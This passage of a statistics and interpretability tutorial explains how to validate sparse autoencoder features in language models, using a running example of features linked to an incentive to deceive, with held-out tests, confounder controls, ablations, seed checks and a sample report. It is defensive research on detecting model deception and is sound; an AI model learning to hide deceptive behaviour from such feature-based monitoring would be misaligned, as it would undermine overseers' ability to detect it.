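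Ablating one feature at a time can miss features that share a role, because removing either of two redundant features may change nothing even if removing both would. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied the same model and task. The feature with the largest Cohen's $d$ seemed to represent cryptographic keys, but ablating it on 45 prompts about keys didn't change the outcome. One possible explanation given in the paper is that several features carry the effect together. The feature also ranked first with only one of the random seeds, so chance may have contributed to its ranking.

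The e-BH procedure allows for any dependence between features, but the e-process is valid only if each new prompt is a fair bet given the earlier ones. Prompts for this task usually come from a small set of sentence templates. If a feature matters for one template by chance, every prompt from that template multiplies the e-value again. To draw conclusions about new templates, researchers should average the results within each template and make one bet per template. The false discovery guarantee covers the 89 candidates only if nobody used the ablation results to choose them.

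### How the methods compare with splitting

The following table gives the chance of detecting a feature in the running example, assuming independent tests and known standard errors. Splitting means choosing the top 200 features on one half of the data and testing them on the other. The table shows each approach under two error limits, a 5% chance of at least one false discovery and a 5% chance of at least five.

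| True z in each half | Split, limit on one or more | Whole dictionary, limit on one or more | Split, limit on five or more | Whole dictionary, limit on five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| 3 | 18% | 34% | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 59% | 84% | 86% | 96% |

Testing the whole dictionary is more powerful in every row. Splitting reduces the number of tests from 16,384 to 200, but this doesn't make up for having half as much data at each stage.

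The methods also differ in what they test and what they assume.

| Method | Null hypothesis for a feature | What it limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | No association with the label | Depends on the correction used for the candidates | Independent splits and a valid test on the held-out split |
| Enkhbayar's knockoffs | No association given the other features tested | Average share of false discoveries | Known distribution of the features; independent texts |
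| Carlson's framework | No effect on how often the feature appears | Chance of $k$ or more false discoveries | Independent texts, a large sample and a small $k$ |
| Khera's procedure | The model doesn't need the feature for the task | Average share of false discoveries, at any stopping point | A valid e-process for each feature |

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another without either test being wrong. Two near-duplicate features that track the label closely would replicate on a held-out split and pass Carlson's test, but might fail with knockoffs. A feature that merely reflects the label could pass all three tests of association and fail Khera's, because ablating it changes nothing. Guo and colleagues point out that neither knockoffs nor ablation tests establish the effect of other interventions, such as strengthening the feature.

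Splitting has two practical advantages that the power table doesn't include. First, it doesn't need p-values to be accurate at the very small thresholds that a whole-dictionary correction requires. With only 200 prompts and many rare features, the normal approximation may be poor that far into the tail.

Splitting the data also lets researchers explore freely on the selection split before the final test. With a whole-dictionary method, they must fix the layer, pooling rule and filters before they look at any labels, or count every version they try.

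*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* takes advantage of this separation.

In this 2026 study, researchers rank features by their association with a label on one split and test them again on an independent one. They call a feature a "candidate" after the first stage, "validated" only after it passes the second stage and tests against matched controls, and "causal" only after interventions on it have the expected effects. Researchers could combine the two approaches by running a whole-dictionary method on the selection split and testing its discoveries on the held-out one. This would reduce statistical power but also test the assumptions behind the first stage. If far fewer features replicated than their strength on the selection split implied, even after allowing for the winner's curse, there would be reason to suspect the Gaussian approximation or the assumption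 of independent texts.

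## What a replicated association does not show

A feature that passes every test described so far is very likely associated with the label in the population the prompts came from. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that the feature represents the concept behind the label, affects what the model writes, or belongs to the model and not just to one autoencoder. A held-out test can't support any of these claims, because each can be false while the association is real.

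### Cues that go with the label

A confounder is something that varies with the label and also affects the feature. In the running example, words like "bonus" might appear only in the incentive prompts. A feature that activates on these words would then be strongly associated with the label in both splits, and in any new prompts written to the same instructions.

A difference in response length also survives splitting, as noted earlier, and it can affect a large part of the dictionary. Suppose that incentive responses are 300 tokens long and the others 200, and that a feature fires at random on one token in a thousand, whatever the text is about. The probability that it fires at least once is

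$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

for the two groups. With 500 responses per label, the difference is 3.0 standard errors from zero. Every feature with that firing rate would have a true $z$ of 3 in each half of the data, and collecting more prompts would only make the association more significant.

### The reasoning-feature study

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often such cues explain a feature's association with reasoning. Their paper, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, is the January preprint of the study cited earlier for its maximum pooling. They compared 1,000 texts containing written-out reasoning with 1,000 texts from a general web collection, all cut to 64 tokens. The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they kept the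 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$.

The average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. With 1,000 texts per group, even 0.68 is about 15 standard errors from zero, so nearly all the associations would replicate on held-out text. But worked solutions to maths problems differ from web pages in topic, format and stock phrases as well as in reasoning.

Ma and colleagues first checked whether a few words were enough to activate each feature. They found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted them into the web texts, either singly or in short sequences. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination, and of 1,036 of the 1,400 candidates across all 14 combinations. The increase was large ($d$ of at least 0.8) for 614 of the 1,400 (44%). The 44% figure is safer, because they classified each feature by its strongest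 response to several ways of inserting tokens.

They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample, over as many as ten rounds:

- Text without reasoning, which counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples.
- A paraphrase of reasoning text, which counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum.

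None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". One counterexample, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, began with "Okay" but contained no reasoning.

The result of 0 out of 248 partly reflects a strict test, because ten rounds of deliberate attempts would probably produce counterexamples for many widely accepted features too. It would help to know how often features with a concrete, well-established meaning fail the same procedure. A feature that responds to "therefore" may also respond to reasoning, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that mix the two, or information about reasoning spread over many features. The token experiment is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a large difference in a feature's activation between two collections of text is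 weak evidence about which of their many differences the feature responds to.

They also offer a theoretical reason why autoencoders may favour cues. Suppose that activations on reasoning text have a component of size 1 in one fixed direction, for a word such as "wait", and another component of the same size spread randomly over $m$ directions, for the many ways of phrasing a step. In an idealised autoencoder with one feature per direction, a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ reduces every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the activation for "wait" falls from 1 to 0.75. If $m$ is 64, a typical activation in the other directions is only 1/8, so most of them disappear. The share of that component's squared size that survives is at most

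$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2},$$

which is about 5% here. Real autoencoders learn their directions during training, so this argument suggests a mechanism without proving that it operates.

### Matched controls and covariate adjustment

The best protection against a confounder is to design the data so that the confounder occurs equally often with both labels. In the running example, the researchers could offer the same bonus for an accurate answer in the prompts that give no incentive to deceive. A feature for "bonus" would then fire under both labels. They could control for length by cutting all responses to the same number of tokens.

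Researchers can also compare each candidate with matched control features that fire about as often and as strongly but have no apparent connection to the concept. In the length example, these controls would show the same eight-point difference in firing rates as the candidate, so the difference would not be evidence that the candidate responds to deception.

If researchers can't change the data, they can adjust for a confounder they have measured. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, developed ways to do this when selecting autoencoder features. In their example from political speech, language about national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed among the states, even though national parks are not a partisan issue.

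Suppose 30% of speeches from states with large parks mention parks, compared with 5% of speeches from other states, regardless of party. If 80% of one party's speeches and 20% of the other's come from states with large parks, then 25% of the first party's speeches mention parks and 10% of the second's do. This 15-point gap would replicate on any new sample of speeches, even though the two parties mention parks at the same rate within each kind of state.

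One of their methods, called demeaning, compares texts only within groups, or strata, that share the same value of the confounder. For text $i$ in stratum $g_i$, it replaces the feature's activation $z_i$ and the label $y_i$ with

$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \bar z^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)},$$

where the bars denote averages over the stratum. A regression on these values uses only the variation within strata. Another version gives rare strata more weight, so that common ones don't dominate.

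Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of US Congress bills, planting known differences between two groups. When the relevant topics were rarest in one group, ordinary selection scored 0.23, the same as a random baseline, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and completeness. The reweighted method scored 0.53, and a method given the right answers scored 0.68.

Demeaning assumes the association has the same direction in every stratum. If a feature is more active under the incentive in short responses and less active in long ones, the two effects can cancel. Xu and colleagues handle such cases by adding the product of the feature and the covariate to the regression, which lets the association differ between strata. This method recovered planted reversals that the others missed. But it scored only 0.21 in the test with rare topics, because most of the products are zero when both the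 feature and the stratum are rare.

Adjustment works only if both labels occur within a stratum, whatever regression is used. If the word "bonus" appears in every incentive prompt and nowhere else, the researchers have nothing to compare. Adjustment can also remove part of a real association, as when researchers adjust for length but deceptive answers are longer because deception takes more explaining.

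### Differently built data

Testing candidate features on data built differently can expose cues nobody thought to measure. For deception, a second dataset might use role-play instead of incentives, or have a judge label each response. If a feature is associated with the label in both datasets, wording that occurs in only one can't explain both associations.

Replication is weaker evidence when the datasets have more in common. Ma and colleagues used two reasoning datasets, one of maths problems and one of general questions, but compared both with the same collection of web text. A feature that fires less on that text for some unrelated reason would look like a reasoning feature in both comparisons. A failed replication is also hard to interpret, because a feature could represent deception for money and have no role in deception during a game.

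### From association to effect

Even a feature that tracks the right concept may have no influence on the model's output. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by ablating the feature. In the running example, they would also need a new outcome, because the label describes the prompt and an intervention on the model cannot change it. They could measure the share of responses that a judge considers deceptive, with and without the feature.

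*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how often strong associations come with matching effects. The study used separate text for training autoencoders, choosing features and testing them. It analysed two layers each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The label was the next token in the text. The study selected features with an enrichment above 4, meaning that a given token came next more than four times as often when the feature fired as it did overall.

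To check that threshold, the study constructed 16 null features, including random directions and distorted copies of real features. All 16 failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2. This was an easy test, because the real features that were copied had enrichments between 137 and 187, and even the mildest distortion removed nearly all of that enrichment.

The study then removed each selected feature's contribution to the model's activations and measured the increase in prediction error. With $\Delta L_C$ as the average increase where the feature's associated token comes next and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ as the average increase elsewhere, the test score is

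$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}(\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C})} .$$

A feature passed if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Each selected feature had three matched controls from the same layer, which fired about as often and about as strongly but were associated with other tokens.

Of the 405 selected features that the study could test this way, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points. The control figure is low partly because at least two of the three controls had to pass. With one control per feature, 2% passed, close to the 2.5% expected by chance. Enrichment is therefore informative about a feature's effect, but more than half of the strongly enriched features failed.

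The 45% pass rate excludes 191 of the 600 selected features because they were associated with tokens that were too rare in the test text. Of these, 118 were associated with the same token, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in the selection text, always in the same article, and never in the test text. Almost a fifth of the selected features therefore depended on one article. Counting the untestable features as failures lowers the pass rate to 31%.

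Parts of the study's analysis, including the definition of a feature's token and the method of ablation, were also changed after the results of a first run were known. The first run gave 46% for selected features and 7% for controls, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the changes.

### When an ablation test can miss an effect

A feature can fail an ablation test because it has no effect or because the test is too insensitive to detect one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* checked the test's sensitivity with positive controls, which are directions that should affect the model's prediction of a chosen token. For each token, the study ablated the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations raises the token's score fastest.

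In the two layers of Pythia-160M, the test detected 79% and 100% of the gradient directions used as positive controls. In Pythia-410M it detected 55% in one layer and 7% in the other, mostly because ablating the gradient direction damaged predictions of other tokens more than predictions of the target token. The controls are therefore little evidence of the test's sensitivity in the larger model. In the smaller model, 40% of the selected features passed while the test detected 90% of the positive controls, so insensitivity to strong effects explains few of the failures. The test could still have missed weaker effects, because the gradient is chosen for its strong influence on the token.

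The result also depends on the intervention. When the study activated features where they are normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. Altogether, 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The activation test had no matched controls, so it is unclear how many features would pass it by raising the scores of many tokens at once.

A test can also fail because of redundancy, as with the e-value ablation tests described earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, cites evidence that other pathways in a model can compensate for an ablation.

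Finding an effect doesn't show what the feature represents, either. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change its answers, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection. They strengthened three of their top-ranked features, one at a time, and found no gains on two sets of difficult questions. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but strengthening one feature reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. This large causal effect is not evidence that the feature represents reasoning, since steering a model strongly in an arbitrary direction can also disrupt it.

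### Why activations do not determine an intervention's effect

Collecting more activations doesn't establish how changing one of them would affect the model's output. Suppose two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal on natural text, and the model's output always equals their common value. The model might compute its output as $x_2$, as $3x_1 - 2x_2$ or as $-x_1 + 2x_2$, and the data would look the same in every case. But raising $x_1$ by 1 while leaving $x_2$ alone would change the output by 0, 3 or −1, respectively.

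Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $H$ be the model's activations, $F(H)$ its output and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activations. For small interventions, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output. If the average change has any component in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, then for every possible value of $\alpha$ there is a function that fits the observed activations and outputs perfectly. The result covers correlations, rank tests, differences in means and any other statistic computed from those observations.

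With enough varied text, activations might vary in every direction, and this particular proof would no longer apply. But Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activations in each group vary in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical intervention lies outside them. Researchers who have the model can avoid the problem by computing the gradient directly, which takes one backward pass per prompt.

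Guo and colleagues compared the observational and gradient-based approaches on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The observational approach fits a linear regression, or probe, that predicts the output from a feature's activation at the last token, and uses its slope to predict the effect of an intervention. For the features they had selected by association, the gradient-based effect was typically 3% to 5% as large as the slope. When ablating a single feature had some effect, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

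The probe's figure looks worse than guessing because a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, where many of the features never fire, so it predicts zero effect for them. A regression that pools activations over the whole text avoids most of these zeros, but Guo and colleagues found that such regressions still exaggerate the effects overall.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can be wrong about large ones. When Guo and colleagues strengthened features to five times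 their highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

### From one dictionary to the model

A replicated association belongs to a feature of one autoencoder. Training starts from random weights set by a numerical seed, and a different seed produces a different dictionary of features. If a feature appears in only one of these dictionaries, it is hard to claim that the model itself has a feature for the concept.

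In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the directions of paired features as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

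In Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per autoencoder, 42% of features were shared between two seeds. Among nine autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared between two seeds. The larger model also had a larger dictionary, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size. Within Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the shared fraction, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with a penalty on activation, like the one in the formula at the start, shared more features than TopK autoencoders.

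A feature found in only one autoencoder can still be meaningful. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activations well, although its closest match in the other autoencoder was unrelated. A missing counterpart weakens the claim that the model has such a feature but leaves the association intact, as in the Boltz-1 study.

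Later studies used different definitions of a match, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Study | What it compared | What counts as a match | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, two seeds | Similar encoder and decoder directions, one to one | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, two seeds | Same | 30% |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Ten language models, several seeds each | Any similar decoder direction | 44–68% |
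| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | The 50 most important features in five of the models | Same | 5–11% |

The low figure in the last row is surprising, because the features most important to a model should be the easiest to find again. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures a feature's importance by its ablation effect, the increase in prediction error when the feature is set to zero. It traces the low figure to a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variation in some models along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, so the combination differs from seed to seed. Removing any one feature from the combination causes a large error, so these features rank highest. When the study removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between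 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match. Researchers who choose candidates by ablation effect should therefore check for such a direction first.

Whether a feature recurs also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The reference had a close match for 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens and 29% of those learned from 50 million. With either amount of data, the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't imply that the features would recur.

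Features that point in the same direction can still fire in different places, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of matched features. In two models that process images, Li ablated a feature and, separately, its match from another seed. The match passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matches passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No matches passed when Li shuffled them among trained features or used an autoencoder with random decoder directions.

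Groups of features may be more stable than single ones. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that features that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small sets of directions that do recur. In the running example, the researchers could train a few more autoencoders, repeat the selection in each, and check whether the replicated features fire on the same responses. If they do, the claim about the model no longer depends on one seed, even if the features don't match one to one. The additional held-out tests count towards the correction for multiple testing.

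### Randomised networks as a control

The same features could appear in every autoencoder tested and still have little to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should also run their methods on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and compare the results with those from the trained model.

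The paper's own example used a randomly initialised version of BERT, an early language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. At the 5% significance level, without correction for multiple testing, many of the network's activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier did better than chance. A correction would probably remove the correlations, but the classifier might still beat chance, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a classifier can use these to recognise a word like "terrible". The paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on random networks and found features that looked interpretable.

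In the running example, the researchers would keep the 2,000 existing responses, feed them through a copy of the model with random weights, train a new autoencoder on its activations and repeat both stages of the screen. If 40 of the 200 candidates replicated in the trained model and 35 in the random one, the words in the responses would be enough to produce about as many replicated associations as the trained model does. If only two replicated in the random model, most of the 40 would probably depend on something the trained model learned.

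Researchers can narrow this down by randomising one block of layers at a time or using a partly trained version of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes passing such controls as a low bar. Unlike a random model, a trained one treats "bonus", "reward" and "prize" as related words, so a feature for payment in general could pass even if it is unrelated to deception.

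## How to report candidate features

Readers can't tell from a name like "deception feature" how thoroughly researchers have tested the feature. A report should therefore use a different phrase for each level of evidence and give the results that justify the phrase.

### Five phrases and the evidence they require

The examples in the table concern two invented features from the running example, numbers 4071 and 9310.

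| Phrase | Evidence it requires | Accurate sentence | Overstated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate feature | A high rank on the selection split | "Feature 4071 ranked third on the selection split." | "Feature 4071 detects deception." |
| Candidate with uncorrected held-out support | p below 0.05 in the selected direction on an independent split, but not after correction | "Feature 9310 passed an uncorrected test, as about 5 of 200 null candidates would." | "The association of feature 9310 replicated." |
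| Replicated association | A pass on an independent split under a rule fixed in advance and corrected for all candidates | "Feature 4071 is more active under the incentive, and this replicated on 100 held-out prompts." | "Feature 4071 represents the intention to deceive." |
| Association replicated in independently built data | A corrected pass on data with different prompts and a different way of labelling | "Feature 4071 is also more active in role-play responses that a judge called deceptive." | "Feature 4071 is active whenever the model deceives." |
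| Feature with a tested causal effect | An intervention that changes a named outcome more than the same intervention on matched controls | "Ablating feature 4071 cut deceptive responses from 41% to 33%. Ablating matched controls changed the share by at most one point." | "Feature 4071 causes deception." |

When researchers retest candidate features on independently built data, they need to correct only for the features they retest. With twelve features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.004. A causal effect doesn't require this kind of replication because it comes from a different experiment. A report should therefore give the causal and replication results separately.

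The matched controls in the last row need care, because a random direction can be too weak a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether models that explain an answer reuse the information that produced it. Each question came with a sentence naming a wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the named option with $R^2 = 0.95$, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. The result would have looked causal with only that control, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the original direction's effect.

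A similar control for feature screening would be to shuffle the labels by prompt, repeat the search, and intervene on the top-ranked features. Eftekharizadeh also recommends reporting how much each intervention changes the activations, because directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes. When an effect doesn't exceed its control, Eftekharizadeh calls it "not established", because a different intervention might still reveal an effect.

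### Testing a description instead of the feature

A feature's name is a separate claim that needs its own test. Cao, Kim and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features to compare 36,081 early-career job advertisements in *Beyond Job Titles*. One feature fired in 38 of 39 data-scientist advertisements in one group and in none of 64 in another. They called it "health- and insurance-sector work", but the same feature had received other labels in earlier comparisons, including "operational analytics". They say they haven't validated it as a healthcare classifier. Reports should therefore identify a feature by its number, layer and autoencoder, and present its name as an interpretation.

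In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) test feature descriptions directly. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an autoencoder on numerical representations of whole texts and selects 20 features that together predict a label. A language model describes each feature, and a second model marks which held-out texts fit each description. The researchers then regress the label on all 20 sets of marks and count the descriptions with p-values below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

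They applied this to headlines and clicks, restaurant reviews and ratings, and speeches in the US Congress and the speaker's party. In each dataset, 15 of the 20 descriptions were significant, or 45 of 60 in total. If none of the descriptions had predicted anything, the expected number of significant descriptions would have been 0.15.

These results are about the descriptions. Let $Z = 1$ when the feature fires, $\hat Z = 1$ when the text fits the description, and $Y$ be a label between 0 and 1. The feature's separation score is

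$$S(Z) = \big|E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\big|,$$

and $S(\hat Z)$ is the same quantity for the description. Movva and colleagues prove that

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z = 0], \Pr[Z = 0]\}},$$

where recall is how often the description fits when the feature fires, and precision is how often the feature fires when the description fits. A sufficiently accurate description of a predictive feature must therefore be predictive too.

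In practice the bound is often too loose to guarantee this. Their descriptions had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.84. If precision and recall are both 0.84, and 95% of texts lack the concept, the two separation scores can differ by as much as 0.17. Only one of the 15 significant descriptions of headlines had a separation score above 0.17.

A description of a feature can fail to predict an outcome even when the feature itself predicts it. For one feature of restaurant reviews, the description "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variance in held-out ratings, while another description, about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem, explained 0.3% and was not significant. A description can also predict the outcome without describing the feature well. For example, "mentions food poisoning" would predict low ratings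 even if it described the feature badly. Researchers who want to make a claim about the feature should test its activations on the held-out split and report the test of the description separately.

The wording also has to match the regression. Since all 20 descriptions are in one model, a significant result means that a description adds information beyond the other 19. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant for the speeches, but by itself it had an AUROC of 0.50 and a separation score of 0.01, so reporting that one party talks about growth more would be misleading.

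The report should also state the unit used to split the data. Movva and colleagues kept identical headlines from appearing in different splits, kept all excerpts of a speech together, and used one excerpt per speech in the held-out data. But they don't report keeping each politician's speeches together. A politician's party is the same in every speech, so the habits of individual speakers could produce some of the associations.

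A report of how many labels were confirmed should also include how many failed. Cao and colleagues ran early experiments on autoencoders they had trained themselves. Five of eight labels passed a check, including "sports", "healthcare" and "pricing", and a separate check also confirmed five of eight. With only eight labels, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 24% to 91%. If they had reported only the ten that passed, readers might have assumed that the labels were nearly always right. Their published catalogue of results also lists unsuccessful and incomplete runs.

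### What a report needs to contain

A reader should be able to reconstruct both the search and the test from the following:

- The model, layer and autoencoder, the dictionary size, and the number of features that fired often enough to be scored.
- The selection rule, including the pooling rule, the association score, any filters and the number of candidates, $K$.
- The unit of the split, and the number of clusters and responses with each label in each split.
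- Every layer, autoencoder and setting that the researchers tried, and which choices they made before looking at the held-out results.
- The selection and held-out estimates for each candidate, side by side, with a held-out interval that allows for clusters.
- The raw and adjusted p-values, the method of correction and the number of tests it covers.
- The number of candidates that passed, and the number that would pass by chance if all were null.
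- The full list of candidates, including those that failed.

Putting the two estimates side by side lets readers see how far the inflated selection estimates fell.

The list of settings matters because research on circuits suggests that settings can change the conclusion. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit behind GPT-2 small's performance on indirect object identification, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about its size and the layers it mainly used.

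Two combinations picked at random from the 7,561 that produced a circuit led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a small circuit in the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the searches found some real structure.

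*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) also found that resampling the data, paraphrasing the prompts or altering the search settings changed the circuits, and it recommends routinely reporting measures of stability. Neither study tested autoencoder features, and Mahale used only one model and one task, so the size of the problem may differ for feature screens. But feature screens involve the same kinds of choices, and researchers can repeat the analysis under other reasonable settings and report every result to show how much those choices matter.

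Mahale's reporting is a good example. The analysis plan and two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome, were ready before the main experiment. The paper reports that 52% of the combinations produced no circuit, with the share ranging from 0.3% to 78% depending on the evaluation metric. One of the seven search methods crashed in all 220 of its configurations, and the paper reports this as a failure instead of leaving the method out.

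### A sample report

The following report uses the running example. All of its results are invented.

> **Features associated with an incentive to deceive**
>
> We wrote 200 prompts, half of which give the model an incentive to deceive, and sampled ten responses to each. We assigned whole prompts to two splits, each with 50 prompts and 500 responses per label. The label records the incentive, not whether a response is deceptive. We cut all responses to 200 tokens.
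>
> We compared autoencoders for three layers, each with 16,384 features, and two pooling rules (mean and maximum). Using cross-validation within the selection split, we chose layer 16 and maximum pooling. In this autoencoder, 12,234 features fired in at least ten selection prompts. We ranked these by the difference in means divided by a clustered standard error and kept the top 200. We fixed this list, the directions and the tests before scoring the held-out split.
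>
> On the held-out split, 30 of the 200 candidates had p-values below 0.05 in the selected direction, compared with about 5 that we would expect if all were null. Another 4 passed in the opposite direction. Twelve associations remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 0.05 for all 200 tests. On the selection split, these twelve features form seven groups with similar activations, so we count them as about seven distinct findings.
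>
> | Feature | Selection difference | Held-out difference (95% interval) | p | Adjusted p | Result |
> |---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | 4071 | 0.61 | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.75) | 0.00002 | 0.005 | Replicated |
> | 11950 | 0.43 | 0.37 (0.13 to 0.61) | 0.0027 | 0.045 | Replicated |
> | 9310 | 0.46 | 0.29 (0.05 to 0.53) | 0.018 | 0.17 | Uncorrected support |
> | 502 | −0.38 | 0.03 (−0.21 to 0.27) | 0.80 | 0.95 | Not replicated |
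>
> Differences are in standard deviations of a feature's activation. The p-values come from t-tests on prompt averages and the intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole prompts. Over all 200 candidates, the average difference in the selected direction fell from 0.36 on the selection split to 0.06 on the held-out split. For the twelve replicated associations, we also computed 99.7% intervals to account for having selected them from the 200. For feature 4071, this interval runs from 0.16 to 0.88.
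>
> We later repeated the held-out tests on the same 200 candidates with mean pooling. Before correction, 24 passed. After correction, nine did, including eight of the original twelve. We have not tested other kinds of incentive or intervened on any feature. The supplement lists all 200 candidates and the number of prompts in which each one fires.

Researchers could summarise this in an abstract as "12 of 200 candidate associations with an incentive to deceive replicated on held-out prompts". They should not claim to have found 30 deception features. They also should not claim that at most 5% of the twelve are false, because the correction limits only the average share of false associations over many studies. The same problem applies to Enkhbayar's claim about 129 features.

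### What to say about the other 18

The 18 candidates that passed only without correction probably include many real associations. Four candidates passed in the wrong direction, which real associations almost never do. This suggests that about 4 of the 30 also passed by chance. Most of these 4 are probably among the 18, because the other 12 had to meet a stricter threshold. That would leave around 14 real associations among the 18, but nobody can tell which ones.

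This estimate is rough, particularly when many of the candidates are near-duplicates. The post hoc bound described earlier is firmer. Twelve of the 30 candidates have p-values of at most 0.003, so the researchers can say with 90% confidence that at least seven of the 30 associations are real, provided the tests meet the bound's assumption of positive dependence. Seven is fewer than the twelve that replicated because the bound holds with a stated probability in each study, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the average proportion of false discoveries across studies.

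A report could fairly describe the group this way: "Another 18 candidates passed without correction. Many of these associations are probably real, but we can't say which, and we don't claim that any particular one replicated." For a single feature, the report should give the estimate, interval and both p-values, as the table does for feature 9310.

Researchers also shouldn't write that the 18 differ from the twelve. Feature 11950 narrowly passed with a p-value of 0.0027, and a feature ranked 13th with a p-value of 0.0035 would have narrowly failed, although the evidence for the two is nearly the same.

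The other 170 candidates aren't necessarily null. The interval for feature 502 excludes an association as large as the one on the selection split, but not a small positive or negative one. It is therefore accurate to write "We found no evidence of an association, and the data are compatible with differences between −0.21 and 0.27," but not "Feature 502 is unrelated to the incentive."

### When no candidate survives

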